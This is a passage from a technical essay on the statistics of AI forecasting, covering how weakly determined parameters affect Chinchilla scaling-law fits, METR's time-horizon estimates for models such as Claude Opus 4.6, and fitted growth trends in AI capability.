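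A simple check is to fix *E* at several values and refit the other parameters each time. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) does this for two families of multimodal AI models, recording the exponents, the fitting error and the compute at which one family overtakes the other. Adding a cutoff for the fitting error, based on the noise in the runs, would turn this check into test inversion.

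### The replication of the Chinchilla fit

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the five-parameter fit using data from a published scatter plot. They converted the plot to a vector graphic, then read each run's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the point's color. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five that had very little data for their size and unusually high losses.

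| Parameter | Original estimate | Replication (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| *A* | 406 | 482 (125) |
| *α* | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| *B* | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| *β* | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| *a* | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |

The new values fit the recovered data much better. They also imply about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original values imply about 70. The published fit looked even worse because the paper rounded *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

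Hoffmann and colleagues' 80% interval for *a* ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues' interval was about 50 times as wide. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, matching the narrower interval would take about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

The cause was a software problem. The original code averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up, and the optimizer stopped before it reached the best fit. The same thing happened each time the code resampled the data, so the estimates hardly moved from their starting values and the interval came out very narrow. Weak identification did not cause the mistake, but a test of proposed values might still have caught it. Hartley's exact test, for example, can check a full set of five values without an optimizer, and it would probably have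 rejected the published values because they fit the recovered data so badly.

The standard error of *B* is large mainly because *B* is the size of the data term after training on a single token, billions of times less data than any run used. If *β* rises by 0.02, *B* must grow by a factor of about 1.6 to keep the data term at 50 billion tokens unchanged, which nearly accounts for its standard error of 62%. Measuring *D* in units of 50 billion tokens would remove most of this uncertainty without changing any prediction, but no change of units would do the same for *E*.

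### What the derivative matrix reveals

Researchers can check for such problems before they train anything. They choose plausible parameter values and build a matrix *J* with one row per planned run and one column per parameter. Each entry is the change in that run's predicted loss per unit change in that parameter. For the simple law *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup>, the row for a run of size *N* is

(1, *N*<sup>−α</sup>, −*A* *N*<sup>−α</sup> ln *N*).

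The singular values of *J* measure how strongly the predictions respond to different combinations of parameter changes. If a singular value is zero, small changes along that combination leave every prediction unchanged, so the planned runs cannot detect them. If each run has independent noise with standard deviation *σ*, the standard error along a combination is *σ* divided by its singular value, so the runs can barely detect changes along a combination whose singular value is close to zero.

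For the middle curve and the four sizes in the range of the data, the singular values are 2.64, 0.77 and 0.044. The smallest corresponds to raising *E* by 0.10, lowering *A* by 0.097 and raising *α* by 0.064 together. The rows of the earlier table differ in almost exactly this way. The next table shows what a fifth run would add if *σ* is 0.01.

| Fifth run | Smallest singular value | Standard error of *E* |
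|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 0.149 |
| 316 million weights | 0.050 | 0.130 |
| 10 billion weights | 0.18 | 0.035 |
| 100 billion weights | 0.34 | 0.018 |

A run in the middle of the range hardly helps, because all the competing curves predict nearly the same loss there. A run at 10 billion weights cuts the standard error by three quarters, but it costs far more, so many scaling studies stay small.

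The diagnostic has two limitations. First, as Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) point out in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, changing a parameter's units changes the eigenvalues of *J*ᵀ*J*, which are the squared singular values. Using the logarithms of the parameters avoids the most arbitrary choices. Second, the matrix describes the fit only near the chosen parameter values. If the four observed losses lay exactly on the middle curve, the Wald interval for *E* would run from 1.5 to 2.1, while test inversion would give about 1.2 to 2.0. The Wald interval is similar in length but leaves out the lowest floors that fit.

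### Runs that all have the same ratio of data to size

After Chinchilla, many researchers fitted scaling laws to runs with one fixed number of tokens per parameter. If that number is 20, then *D* = 20*N* and the data term *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> becomes (*B*/20<sup>β</sup>)/*N*<sup>β</sup>. If *α* and *β* are equal, the size and data terms combine into (*A* + *B*/20<sup>α</sup>)/*N*<sup>α</sup>. The runs then determine the sum in brackets but not *A* and *B* separately.

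In practice the exponents are close but not equal. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) analyzed this case in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, using the condition number of *J*ᵀ*J*, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. For *A* and *B*, the condition number grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. With the original Chinchilla exponents and a single tokens-per-parameter ratio, they calculated that the interval for *A* alone would be about 10,000 times as wide as that for the combined coefficient.

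Their remedy is to train at two very different ratios of tokens to weights, with half the runs at each and a wide spread of sizes. Moving the two ratios further apart helps more than adding others in between. For example, 20 runs split between 20 and 400 tokens per weight meet their target for the condition number. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail a quick version of the check but pass an exact calculation for their own training sizes, so they advise computing the exact value before training. Of 24 published designs they screened, 13 failed the quick check. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed.

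Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 small AI models with 5 to 77 million weights. They compared a grid, which combined ten sizes with twelve amounts of data, with a design that used twelve ratios between 1 and 5. The second design fitted its own data better, but the grid predicted new runs better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. Those comparisons reused the same training runs with different random starts of the fitting software, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,500 independent comparisons would be. Across ten public collections of other researchers' runs, the grid-like subsets predicted better only half the time at the paper's standard target.

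On Wikipedia text, the best model size grew as *C*<sup>0.36</sup> in the fit to one design and as *C*<sup>0.68</sup> in the fit to the other, the grid. The grid fit still put *E* at zero, the lowest value allowed. Varying the ratio of data to model size lets a fit estimate *A* and *B* separately, but estimating *E* well also requires runs large enough for the curve to start flattening.

### When loose parameters still give tight predictions

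The four-run example shows how a prediction can be precise when the parameters are not. The standard errors of *E* and *α* are 0.149 and 0.096, so neither is known well. But the fitted curve at 316 million weights, inside the range of the data, has a standard error of 0.008. The errors in *E*, *A* and *α* almost cancel there, because the data rule out combinations that would change the loss at nearby sizes.

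Many sciences use models whose parameters are poorly determined by the data. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) examined three biological models in which the set of well-fitting parameter values was more than a thousand times as long as it was wide. Predictions could still be precise if they changed little along the length of the set. Transtrum and colleagues explain that such models work like interpolation between observations.

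Extrapolation gradually removes this protection. In the four-run example, the standard error of the predicted loss rises to 0.051 at 10 billion weights and 0.089 at 100 billion. As size goes to infinity, the prediction approaches *E*, which has a standard error of 0.149. A prediction can also fail without a change in size. If all the runs had 20 tokens per weight, a prediction for 200 tokens per weight would depend on *A* and *B* separately.

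Chinchilla's advice on dividing compute is fairly robust because it depends on combinations of parameters that the data determine well. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outlying runs back, the estimate of *B* jumped to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650, but the recommended ratio rose only to about 26 tokens per weight. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice held up when the analysis was perturbed. The advice is less certain for budgets far beyond the data. At 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per weight.

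### Extrapolating to much larger runs

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far equally good fits can diverge. They applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the compute needed to reach the same loss was 14 to 146 times higher on the most pessimistic of these curves than on the most optimistic.

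Part of that spread comes from poor optimization, since the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. Better software would not remove all of it, because in an artificial dataset, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei's method can find the range of predictions from all curves within such a tolerance. This resembles test inversion, but the tolerance is not based on the noise in the runs, so the range has no stated coverage.

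One of their four datasets comes from Delphi, a set of AI models. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the team registered a forecast of its largest model's final loss before training it, using runs with 300 times less compute. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. This is good evidence that a careful recipe can extrapolate well, but it does not show that the runs ruled out other forecasts, because a team can pick the right curve from several that fit equally well.

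The formula may also be wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula describes their data well when fitted to all of it, but when fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicts the larger ones less well as the gap in compute grows. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that fitted parameters nearly always depended on the window of data used for the fit.

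### Choosing runs for the forecast

A forecast does not need every parameter, so researchers can choose runs that directly reduce the forecast's error. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that picks one run at a time. It tracks several parameter sets that fit the runs so far and estimates how much each possible new run would reduce the uncertainty at the target scale. This includes the uncertainty around each fit and the disagreement between fits. The method then weighs the expected reduction against the cost of the run.

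Li and colleagues tested this method of choosing runs on 65 scaling laws in eight groups. With 10% of the budget, or 50% for two of the groups, its predictions were on average at least as accurate as those from all the available runs. An older method that also targets the prediction, but considers only one fit, did almost as well. Choosing runs to estimate the parameters as precisely as possible did much worse on the hardest group. Using all the runs sometimes gave worse predictions than using a few, because the formulas were only approximate and fitting the many small runs made the curve fit the large ones less well.

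White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, identified a related problem in biology. Experiments that separate poorly determined parameters can also make details missing from the formula important, so that the formula no longer fits. The Chinchilla data probably contain an example. Runs with extreme ratios of data to model size are the most useful for separating *A* from *B*, but the five runs that the formula fitted worst had the fewest tokens per weight. Researchers who add runs with a wider range of ratios therefore need to check the fit again, and preferably hold out some large runs to test the forecast.

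### From loss to performance on tasks

Even an accurate forecast of loss isn't enough to predict which tasks an AI model will be able to do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data on the relationship between loss and task performance. After a suitable transformation, performance closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the setup could completely change the trend.

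One reason may be that average loss hides differences between models. Two models can have the same average while one is better at predicting code and the other at predicting news. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict task accuracy from the losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network outperformed the usual method, which fits an S-curve to average loss, by 44%.

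*Small-Scale Experiments* reports more favorable results for average loss, provided that the training data stay the same. It found that accuracy on several tasks followed the same trend with loss under both designs. Changing the data breaks this relationship, and developers change their data from one AI model to the next. A robust confidence set for the loss would not reveal the break, because the runs used to compute it contain no information about the new data.

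## Estimating one AI model's ability from a set of tasks

Each point on METR's chart is an estimate of one AI model's ability, based on which tasks it passed and failed. That estimate can be poorly determined even when the trend through all the points is clear.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's procedure. The suite that METR adopted in January 2026 has 66 single-step tasks that take people less than a minute, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 157 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, take people up to 30 hours. The remaining five tasks are machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

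An AI model attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR counts each attempt as a pass or a failure. It then fits this curve to the results:

*p* = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *p* is the probability that the AI model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *σ* is the same function as in the S-curve for growth. The 50% horizon is *h*, and *β* is the steepness of the curve. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed results most likely. It gives each task in a family of *n* similar tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, so that large families don't dominate. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate *q*:

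*h*<sub>q</sub> = *h*(1/*q* − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>.

The 80% horizon is therefore *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

METR resamples with a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The three levels are necessary because repeated attempts at one task are far from independent. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed every attempt at another third. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures. The actual share is 83%, so extra attempts add much less information than extra tasks.

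### Dividing by the slope

METR's curve is a straight line in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With *α* = *β* log *h*, the log-odds are *α* − *β* log *t*, which is zero (even odds) when log *t* = *α*/*β*. The log of the horizon is therefore an intercept divided by a slope, and it has the same weakness as other ratios.

An analyst can estimate the slope only if the AI model's success rate declines within the range of task lengths tested. If the AI model passed every attempt, any horizon beyond the longest task would fit perfectly with a steep enough curve, so a valid confidence set for the horizon would have no upper limit. If it passed nearly every attempt, there would be few failures from which to estimate how fast its success rate declines. Kwa and colleagues note that measuring a horizon accurately takes many tasks of about that length.

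Suppose the fitted log-odds are 1.5 for a one-hour task and fall by 0.42 each time the human time doubles, with uncorrelated standard errors of 0.15 and 0.085. These numbers are invented, but they give a curve much like METR's for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon is 1.5/0.42, or 3.6 doublings above one hour, which is about 12 hours.

| Quantity | Estimate | Wald interval | Fieller set |
|---|---|---|---|
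| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 4.0 to 36 hours | 5.2 to 68 hours |
| 80% horizon | 1.2 hours | 0.7 to 2.0 hours | 0.7 to 2.1 hours |

The 80% horizon is close to one hour, where an error in the slope hardly moves the curve. The 50% horizon is 3.6 doublings longer, so the same error is multiplied by 3.6 there. One set of results can therefore determine the 80% horizon well but the 50% horizon badly.

### Claude Opus 4.6

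METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart in February 2026 and, after a correction in March, put its 50% horizon at just under 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. On a logarithmic scale, the interval extends about twice as far above the estimate as below it, as in the Fieller set above.

A bootstrap can produce this shape. If the resampled intercepts and slopes are roughly normal and the slopes stay well above zero, the percentiles of their ratio nearly match the Fieller limits, so a percentile interval avoids the main fault of the Wald interval. In the invented example, the slope is almost five standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a first-stage F of about 24. By the usual rule of thumb, the horizon would not count as weakly identified.

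But this reassurance depends on assuming that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line from one-second tasks to 30-hour ones. An analyst could instead assume only that success rates never rise as tasks take humans longer. A horizon above 30 hours would then mean that the AI model passes at least half of its attempts at every shorter task length. The data could rule this out only if the model clearly failed more than half of its attempts at the longest tasks.

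Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 reliably solved four of 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and solved another ten at least some of the time. With one independent attempt at each task, an analyst could reject a 50% success rate as too high only if the model passed four or fewer. Without the logistic curve, Opus 4.6's results put no upper limit on its time horizon.

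More long tasks would help narrow the uncertainty. METR reports that when it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But for Opus 4.6, released a few months later, the upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR added tasks far longer than those in the original suite.

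### What the bootstrap leaves out

Resampling works especially poorly for an AI model that fails few tasks. Suppose all of its failures came from three of the 79 task families. About 5% of the resampled datasets would contain none of those families and would give an infinite horizon. Because this is more than the 2.5% of resamples that lie above a 95% interval, the interval's upper end would be infinite. If the failures came from five families, only 0.6% of resamples would contain none of them, and the upper end would be finite. Whether the interval has a finite upper end can therefore depend on how a designer grouped a few tasks.

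The bootstrap also treats the recorded human times as exact and fits the same kind of curve every time. It can't draw any task longer than those in the suite, so an upper limit of 66 hours comes from extending the curve to more than twice the length of the longest task.

Testing proposed horizons one at a time would handle the first of these problems better. For each horizon, the analyst would fit only the slope and check whether the remaining errors average zero, allowing for correlation within families. Like the AR test, this method can return a set with no upper limit. The analyst would still have to assume that the logistic curve and the human times are correct.

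### Twelve hours or seven?

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which Alexander Barry wrote for METR in March 2026, examined those assumptions. It began with a mistake in METR's analysis. The fitting procedure had included regularization, a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty had lengthened the horizons of the strongest AI models. Removing it shortened recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

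The study then changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so it fits badly when an AI model occasionally fails one. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50%. Fitting flattens the curve to reduce such losses, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without the easy failures, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

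| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt under 15 minutes counted as a pass | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjustment for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

Barry also tried curves with thicker tails, least-squares fits and methods that assume no particular formula. Reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. In the invented example, the Fieller set for the 80% horizon spans a factor of about 3, so the choice of curve could matter almost as much as sampling error.

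The private-only estimate excludes the 15% or so of tasks whose text is public. Most AI models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Nearly all of the fall came from excluding the five machine-learning research problems, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the research problems. Barry suspects that the fall just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

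METR concluded that reasonable choices generally give estimates within the published interval, and that the selection of tasks remains the largest source of uncertainty. But most of the changes lower the estimate, and together they bring it close to the interval's lower end of 5.3 hours, so 12 hours isn't a neutral midpoint.

### Errors in the human times

METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Barry compared repeated timings of the same tasks and found that about 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of the true value. About 80% of the estimates made without timing anyone were within a factor of four.

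Random errors in an explanatory variable flatten the fitted slope, so they affect estimates for the strongest AI models much as the penalty did. The longest recorded times are also likely to be overestimates, since some tasks rank among the longest partly because of error. As a simple check, capping all human times at eight hours shortened recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

Barry also used SIMEX, a method that adds extra noise to the human times, measures how the horizon responds, and extrapolates back to no noise. This gave the figure of 7 h 38 min for Opus 4.6. The extrapolation is itself poorly determined. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. Barry could not make the adjustment with local regression, which assumes no formula for the curve, because some of the fitted curves never fell to 50%. Such a curve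 has no horizon within the range of the tasks, as one would expect if the data alone set no upper limit.

Other errors in the human times have the opposite effect. METR averages only successful attempts, and Kwa and colleagues found that the failure rate on the longest tasks was often above 50%. The recorded times for those tasks may therefore be too short, which would make the AI models look weaker. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Including random uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3.

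A model's estimated horizon also depends on which people are timed. On a few real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Resampling would not reveal that difference, because it concerns what an hour of human time means. An error that multiplied all human times by the same factor would multiply every AI model's horizon by that factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon, because an easy or hard selection of tasks shifts the horizons of all AI models together.

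### One slope for every AI model

If a weak slope causes the trouble, one solution is to estimate it from more data. Barry refitted the logistic curve with a single slope for all AI models, so that only the horizon differed between them. Barry then compared this version with others by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. The shared slope predicted better than any alternative in the study, including the separate slopes that METR uses.

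Sharing the slope makes the denominator of *α*/*β* much more precise, because other AI models' failures help to estimate it. But it requires assuming that success falls with human time at the same rate for all of them. Estimating each slope separately avoids that assumption, but the extra noise apparently outweighs the benefit.

A specification can predict well over the whole suite and still give a poor estimate of one AI model's 50% point. Nguyen and Fithian compared the two specifications on 12 scores, and the shared slope did better on 11. The remaining score weights every task equally and measures only how well horizons for success rates near 50% separate passes from failures. That result is weak evidence against the shared slope, but of the 12 scores, this one is the closest to what METR's chart shows.

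### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. They analyzed 26 AI models on all 228 tasks with their equation *α* − *βf*(log₂ *t*), where *f* is the spline. All the AI models share *f* and the slope *β*, and *f* cannot fall as human time rises.

A second version draws on item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that jointly estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers. It allows tasks that take humans the same time to differ in difficulty, both individually and by family, and it allows for correlation between repeated attempts.

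The spline is almost a straight line over most of the range but is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, meaning that the suite's half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI models than its two-minute ones. On held-out task families, both versions scored better than the shared straight line on every reported measure, including those that depend only on the 50% or 80% horizons. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, all three specifications gave nearly the same curve, so the spline does not resolve the uncertainty about Opus 4.6.

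Within the flat stretch, a horizon is weakly identified for a different reason. If the log-odds fell there by only 0.05 per doubling of human time, rather than 0.42, an error of 0.1 in the log-odds would move the 50% point by two doublings, or a factor of four. Where the curve is steeper, the same error would move it by less than 20%. A test that kept every human time at which success could plausibly be 50% might keep the whole range from 2 to 30 minutes.

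METR's straight line hides this because it gives the curve the same steepness everywhere. When METR changed its suite in January 2026, its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The new estimate was below the old 95% interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes, even though the two suites shared most of their tasks. The flat stretch may partly explain the drop, although METR believes the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

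The flat stretch also means that the same number of doublings can require different gains in ability. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 takes 3.3 doublings, as does going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so both steps cover the same distance on METR's chart. But the first requires a much smaller gain in ability, because tasks hardly get more difficult between 3 and 30 minutes. A period of rapid doubling could therefore mean that AI models were improving quickly or that they were crossing a flat part of the scale.

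Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the abilities *α* when this is a concern. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own spline did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability, with an axis that is only roughly in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth it shows.

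The distinction matters more for forecasts in units of human time, such as when AI models will complete month-long tasks. Such forecasts require converting time to difficulty for tasks well beyond 30 hours, where these 228 tasks provide no data. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight part of the curve to continue for longer tasks, and the curve could have another flat or steep stretch.

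## Growth trends fitted across successive AI models

Many forecasts rest on one number, the doubling time that METR derives from the slope of its trend line.

### The doubling time depends on where the data start

METR published the first such trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer run. In January 2026, METR moved to its larger task suite and reported a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for AI models released since 2023.

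Much of this apparent speed-up comes from comparing different periods. METR's January announcement gives both suites' results for the same starting dates:

| Data from | Old task suite | New task suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun the oldest AI models, so the new figure for 2019 combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for the rest.

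The doubling time fell from 196 days to 131 for two reasons, which contributed about equally. Dropping the AI models from before 2023 shortens it to 165 days on the old tasks. The rest of the fall comes from the new tasks and a smaller selection of AI models. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper.

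The new figures are 1.9 doublings per year when the trend is fitted from 2019, 2.8 from 2023 and 4.1 from 2024. If growth had been constant, the starting date would matter only through noise, so growth has probably accelerated. METR's 2025 report had already mentioned a possible doubling every three to five months since 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, points out that only six data points supported that faster rate.

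### Testing the trend on seven frontier AI models

The January announcement contains enough data to try the transferred test on real AI models. It gives horizons on the new suite for seven models, each with a longer horizon than those before it: GPT-4 (3.5 minutes), its November 2023 version (3.6), GPT-4o (5), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60), o3 (121), GPT-5 (214) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320). None of the seven came out between May 2024 and February 2025, when several other frontier models were released. Even so, an ordinary regression on their release dates gives a doubling time of 131 days, the same as METR's.

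The table shows what these seven points determine, assuming independent normal errors. The threshold is a horizon of 1,000 hours, about half a working year.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 95% set |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, straight line | 131 days | 96 to 206 days |
| Date of a 1,000-hour horizon, straight line | August 2028 | August 2027 to December 2030 |
| Curvature, in doublings per year squared | 0.93 | −0.19 to 2.04 |
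| Doubling time in November 2025, quadratic | 69 days | 44 to 167 days |
| Date of a 1,000-hour horizon, quadratic | December 2026 | June 2026 onwards, with no upper end |
| Date of takeoff to infinity | – | no upper end |
| Ceiling of an S-curve | – | no upper end |

The line's slope is seven standard errors from zero, so every quantity that depends only on the line has a bounded confidence set. The interval for the doubling time is wider than METR's 107 to 161 days because it reflects the scatter of AI models around the line, whereas METR's reflects the choice of tasks.

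The curvature is 2.3 standard errors from zero, below the cutoff of 2.78 for four degrees of freedom. The estimate is large, implying that the growth rate rises by almost two doublings per year every year, but with only seven points we can't rule out a straight line or even a slight slowdown. The data therefore set no latest date for the quadratic's crossing or for the takeoff. An S-curve with an infinite ceiling also passes the test, so the data put no upper limit on the ceiling.

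Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, ten weeks after the last of the seven models. The straight line predicts a horizon of 7 hours for it, and the quadratic predicts 18 hours. METR's corrected estimate was 12 hours, roughly midway between them on a logarithmic scale.

Adding Opus 4.6 as an eighth point raises the curvature's t statistic to 2.60, just above the new cutoff of 2.57, so the set of crossing dates becomes bounded. But the January estimates predate the correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which cut recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. Lowering the figure for Opus 4.5 alone by 10% reduces the statistic to about 2.46, and the set again has no upper bound. Because a small revision to one AI model's score can change whether the 95% set for this trend is bounded, the curvature's full interval is more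 informative than whether the set is bounded.

Later AI models would help most, because points at the end of the series carry the most information about curvature. But METR measures those points worst. Its January suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the fitted quadratic passed that level in early 2026.

### Moss's four curves

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, uses individual task results instead of one horizon per AI model. It fits an item-response model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Each task also has a discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates strong AI models from weak ones. The log-odds of success equal the discrimination multiplied by the difference between the AI model's ability and the task's difficulty.

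Moss then made ability a function of release date and estimated everything together. METR works in two stages, first estimating the horizons and then fitting a line to them as though they were observed data. The joint approach carries uncertainty about the tasks into the trend, but it still treats the human times as exact, and Moss warns that this makes the intervals too narrow.

| Shape of the trend | Parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
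|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | 4 | almost never | almost never |

For the one-month horizon, the straight-line and quadratic forecasts differ by 10 months on average, which is less than the width of the straight line's interval. For the 125-year horizon, they differ by 31 months, which is more than the width of that interval, so the straight-line forecast alone omits the larger source of uncertainty, the choice of curve.

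Moss compared the shapes by leave-one-out predictive score, which sums the log-probability that each specification gives to every observation when fitted to all the others. The four totals differed by at most about six points, which is tiny when spread over the results of more than a dozen AI models on 228 tasks. The score is also a weak test of a trend, because when one result is missing, the AI model's results on the other tasks still show how able it is, whatever the shape of the trend. Testing which shape forecasts best requires leaving out whole AI models, preferably the latest.

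Moss's quadratic forecasts have finite upper limits, whereas the seven-model test gave none, probably because Moss assumes that the quadratic can't bend downwards. Moss describes it as accelerating and notes that every shape except the S-curve eventually crosses any threshold, which isn't true of a parabola that bends downwards. With downward bends excluded, the slowest possible quadratic is a straight line, whose crossing date is bounded. An analyst may have good reasons to exclude a slowdown, but the upper limit then depends on that assumption as much as on the data.

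The power law can describe growth that is slower or faster than exponential, but its posterior gave no support to slower-than-exponential growth. Moss's estimate of a takeoff date hardly moved from its prior, for the same reason that the seven-model test gives a confidence set for the takeoff date with no upper limit. A Bayesian interval for that date, reported alone, would not have shown how little the estimate had moved.

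Thomas Kwa, the METR commenter who wanted to include data back to 2019, guessed that a straight line and a slightly superexponential power law would fit the longer record best. When Moss refitted the four shapes, their scores were even closer than before, within about three points of each other. The older AI models added a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

Kwa was right that a longer record can separate smooth curves, since they have more room to diverge. But if the record has a kink, all of them are wrong, and the least wrong one may not give the best forecast. Judging by eye, Moss thought that two straight lines meeting at about the release of OpenAI's o1 would fit METR's original chart better, but did not run the fit.

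### Errors that move the level but not the slope

Criticisms of the horizons themselves have had little effect on the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. Errors common to every horizon also have a limited effect on a crossing date. The factor of 2.3 from a systematic error in the human times equals 1.2 doublings, which shifts the crossing date by about five months at the current doubling time, however distant the threshold.

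METR's March correction changed the slope because it affected recent AI models more than older ones. The seven-model series spans 2.7 years and about 7.5 doublings. A 20% cut at the end and none at the start would remove 0.3 doublings, lengthening the doubling time by only about 4%.

The level of the time horizon is far less certain for an 80% success rate. Moss's specification gives the latest AI model an 80% horizon of around 110 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length. Allowing for the spread in difficulty among tasks of the same length reduces this to about 5 minutes. Kwa replied that METR's own figure was 42 minutes, and a statistician who works with METR had a Bayesian version that gave results about twice as high. Part of the disagreement is over tasks that no human completed under timed conditions. Their lengths are rough estimates, and Moss's method counts the error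 in those estimates as real variation in difficulty. On Moss's straight-line trend, switching from the 110-minute definition to the 5-minute one delays the projected date of a 125-year horizon from December 2032 to August 2034.

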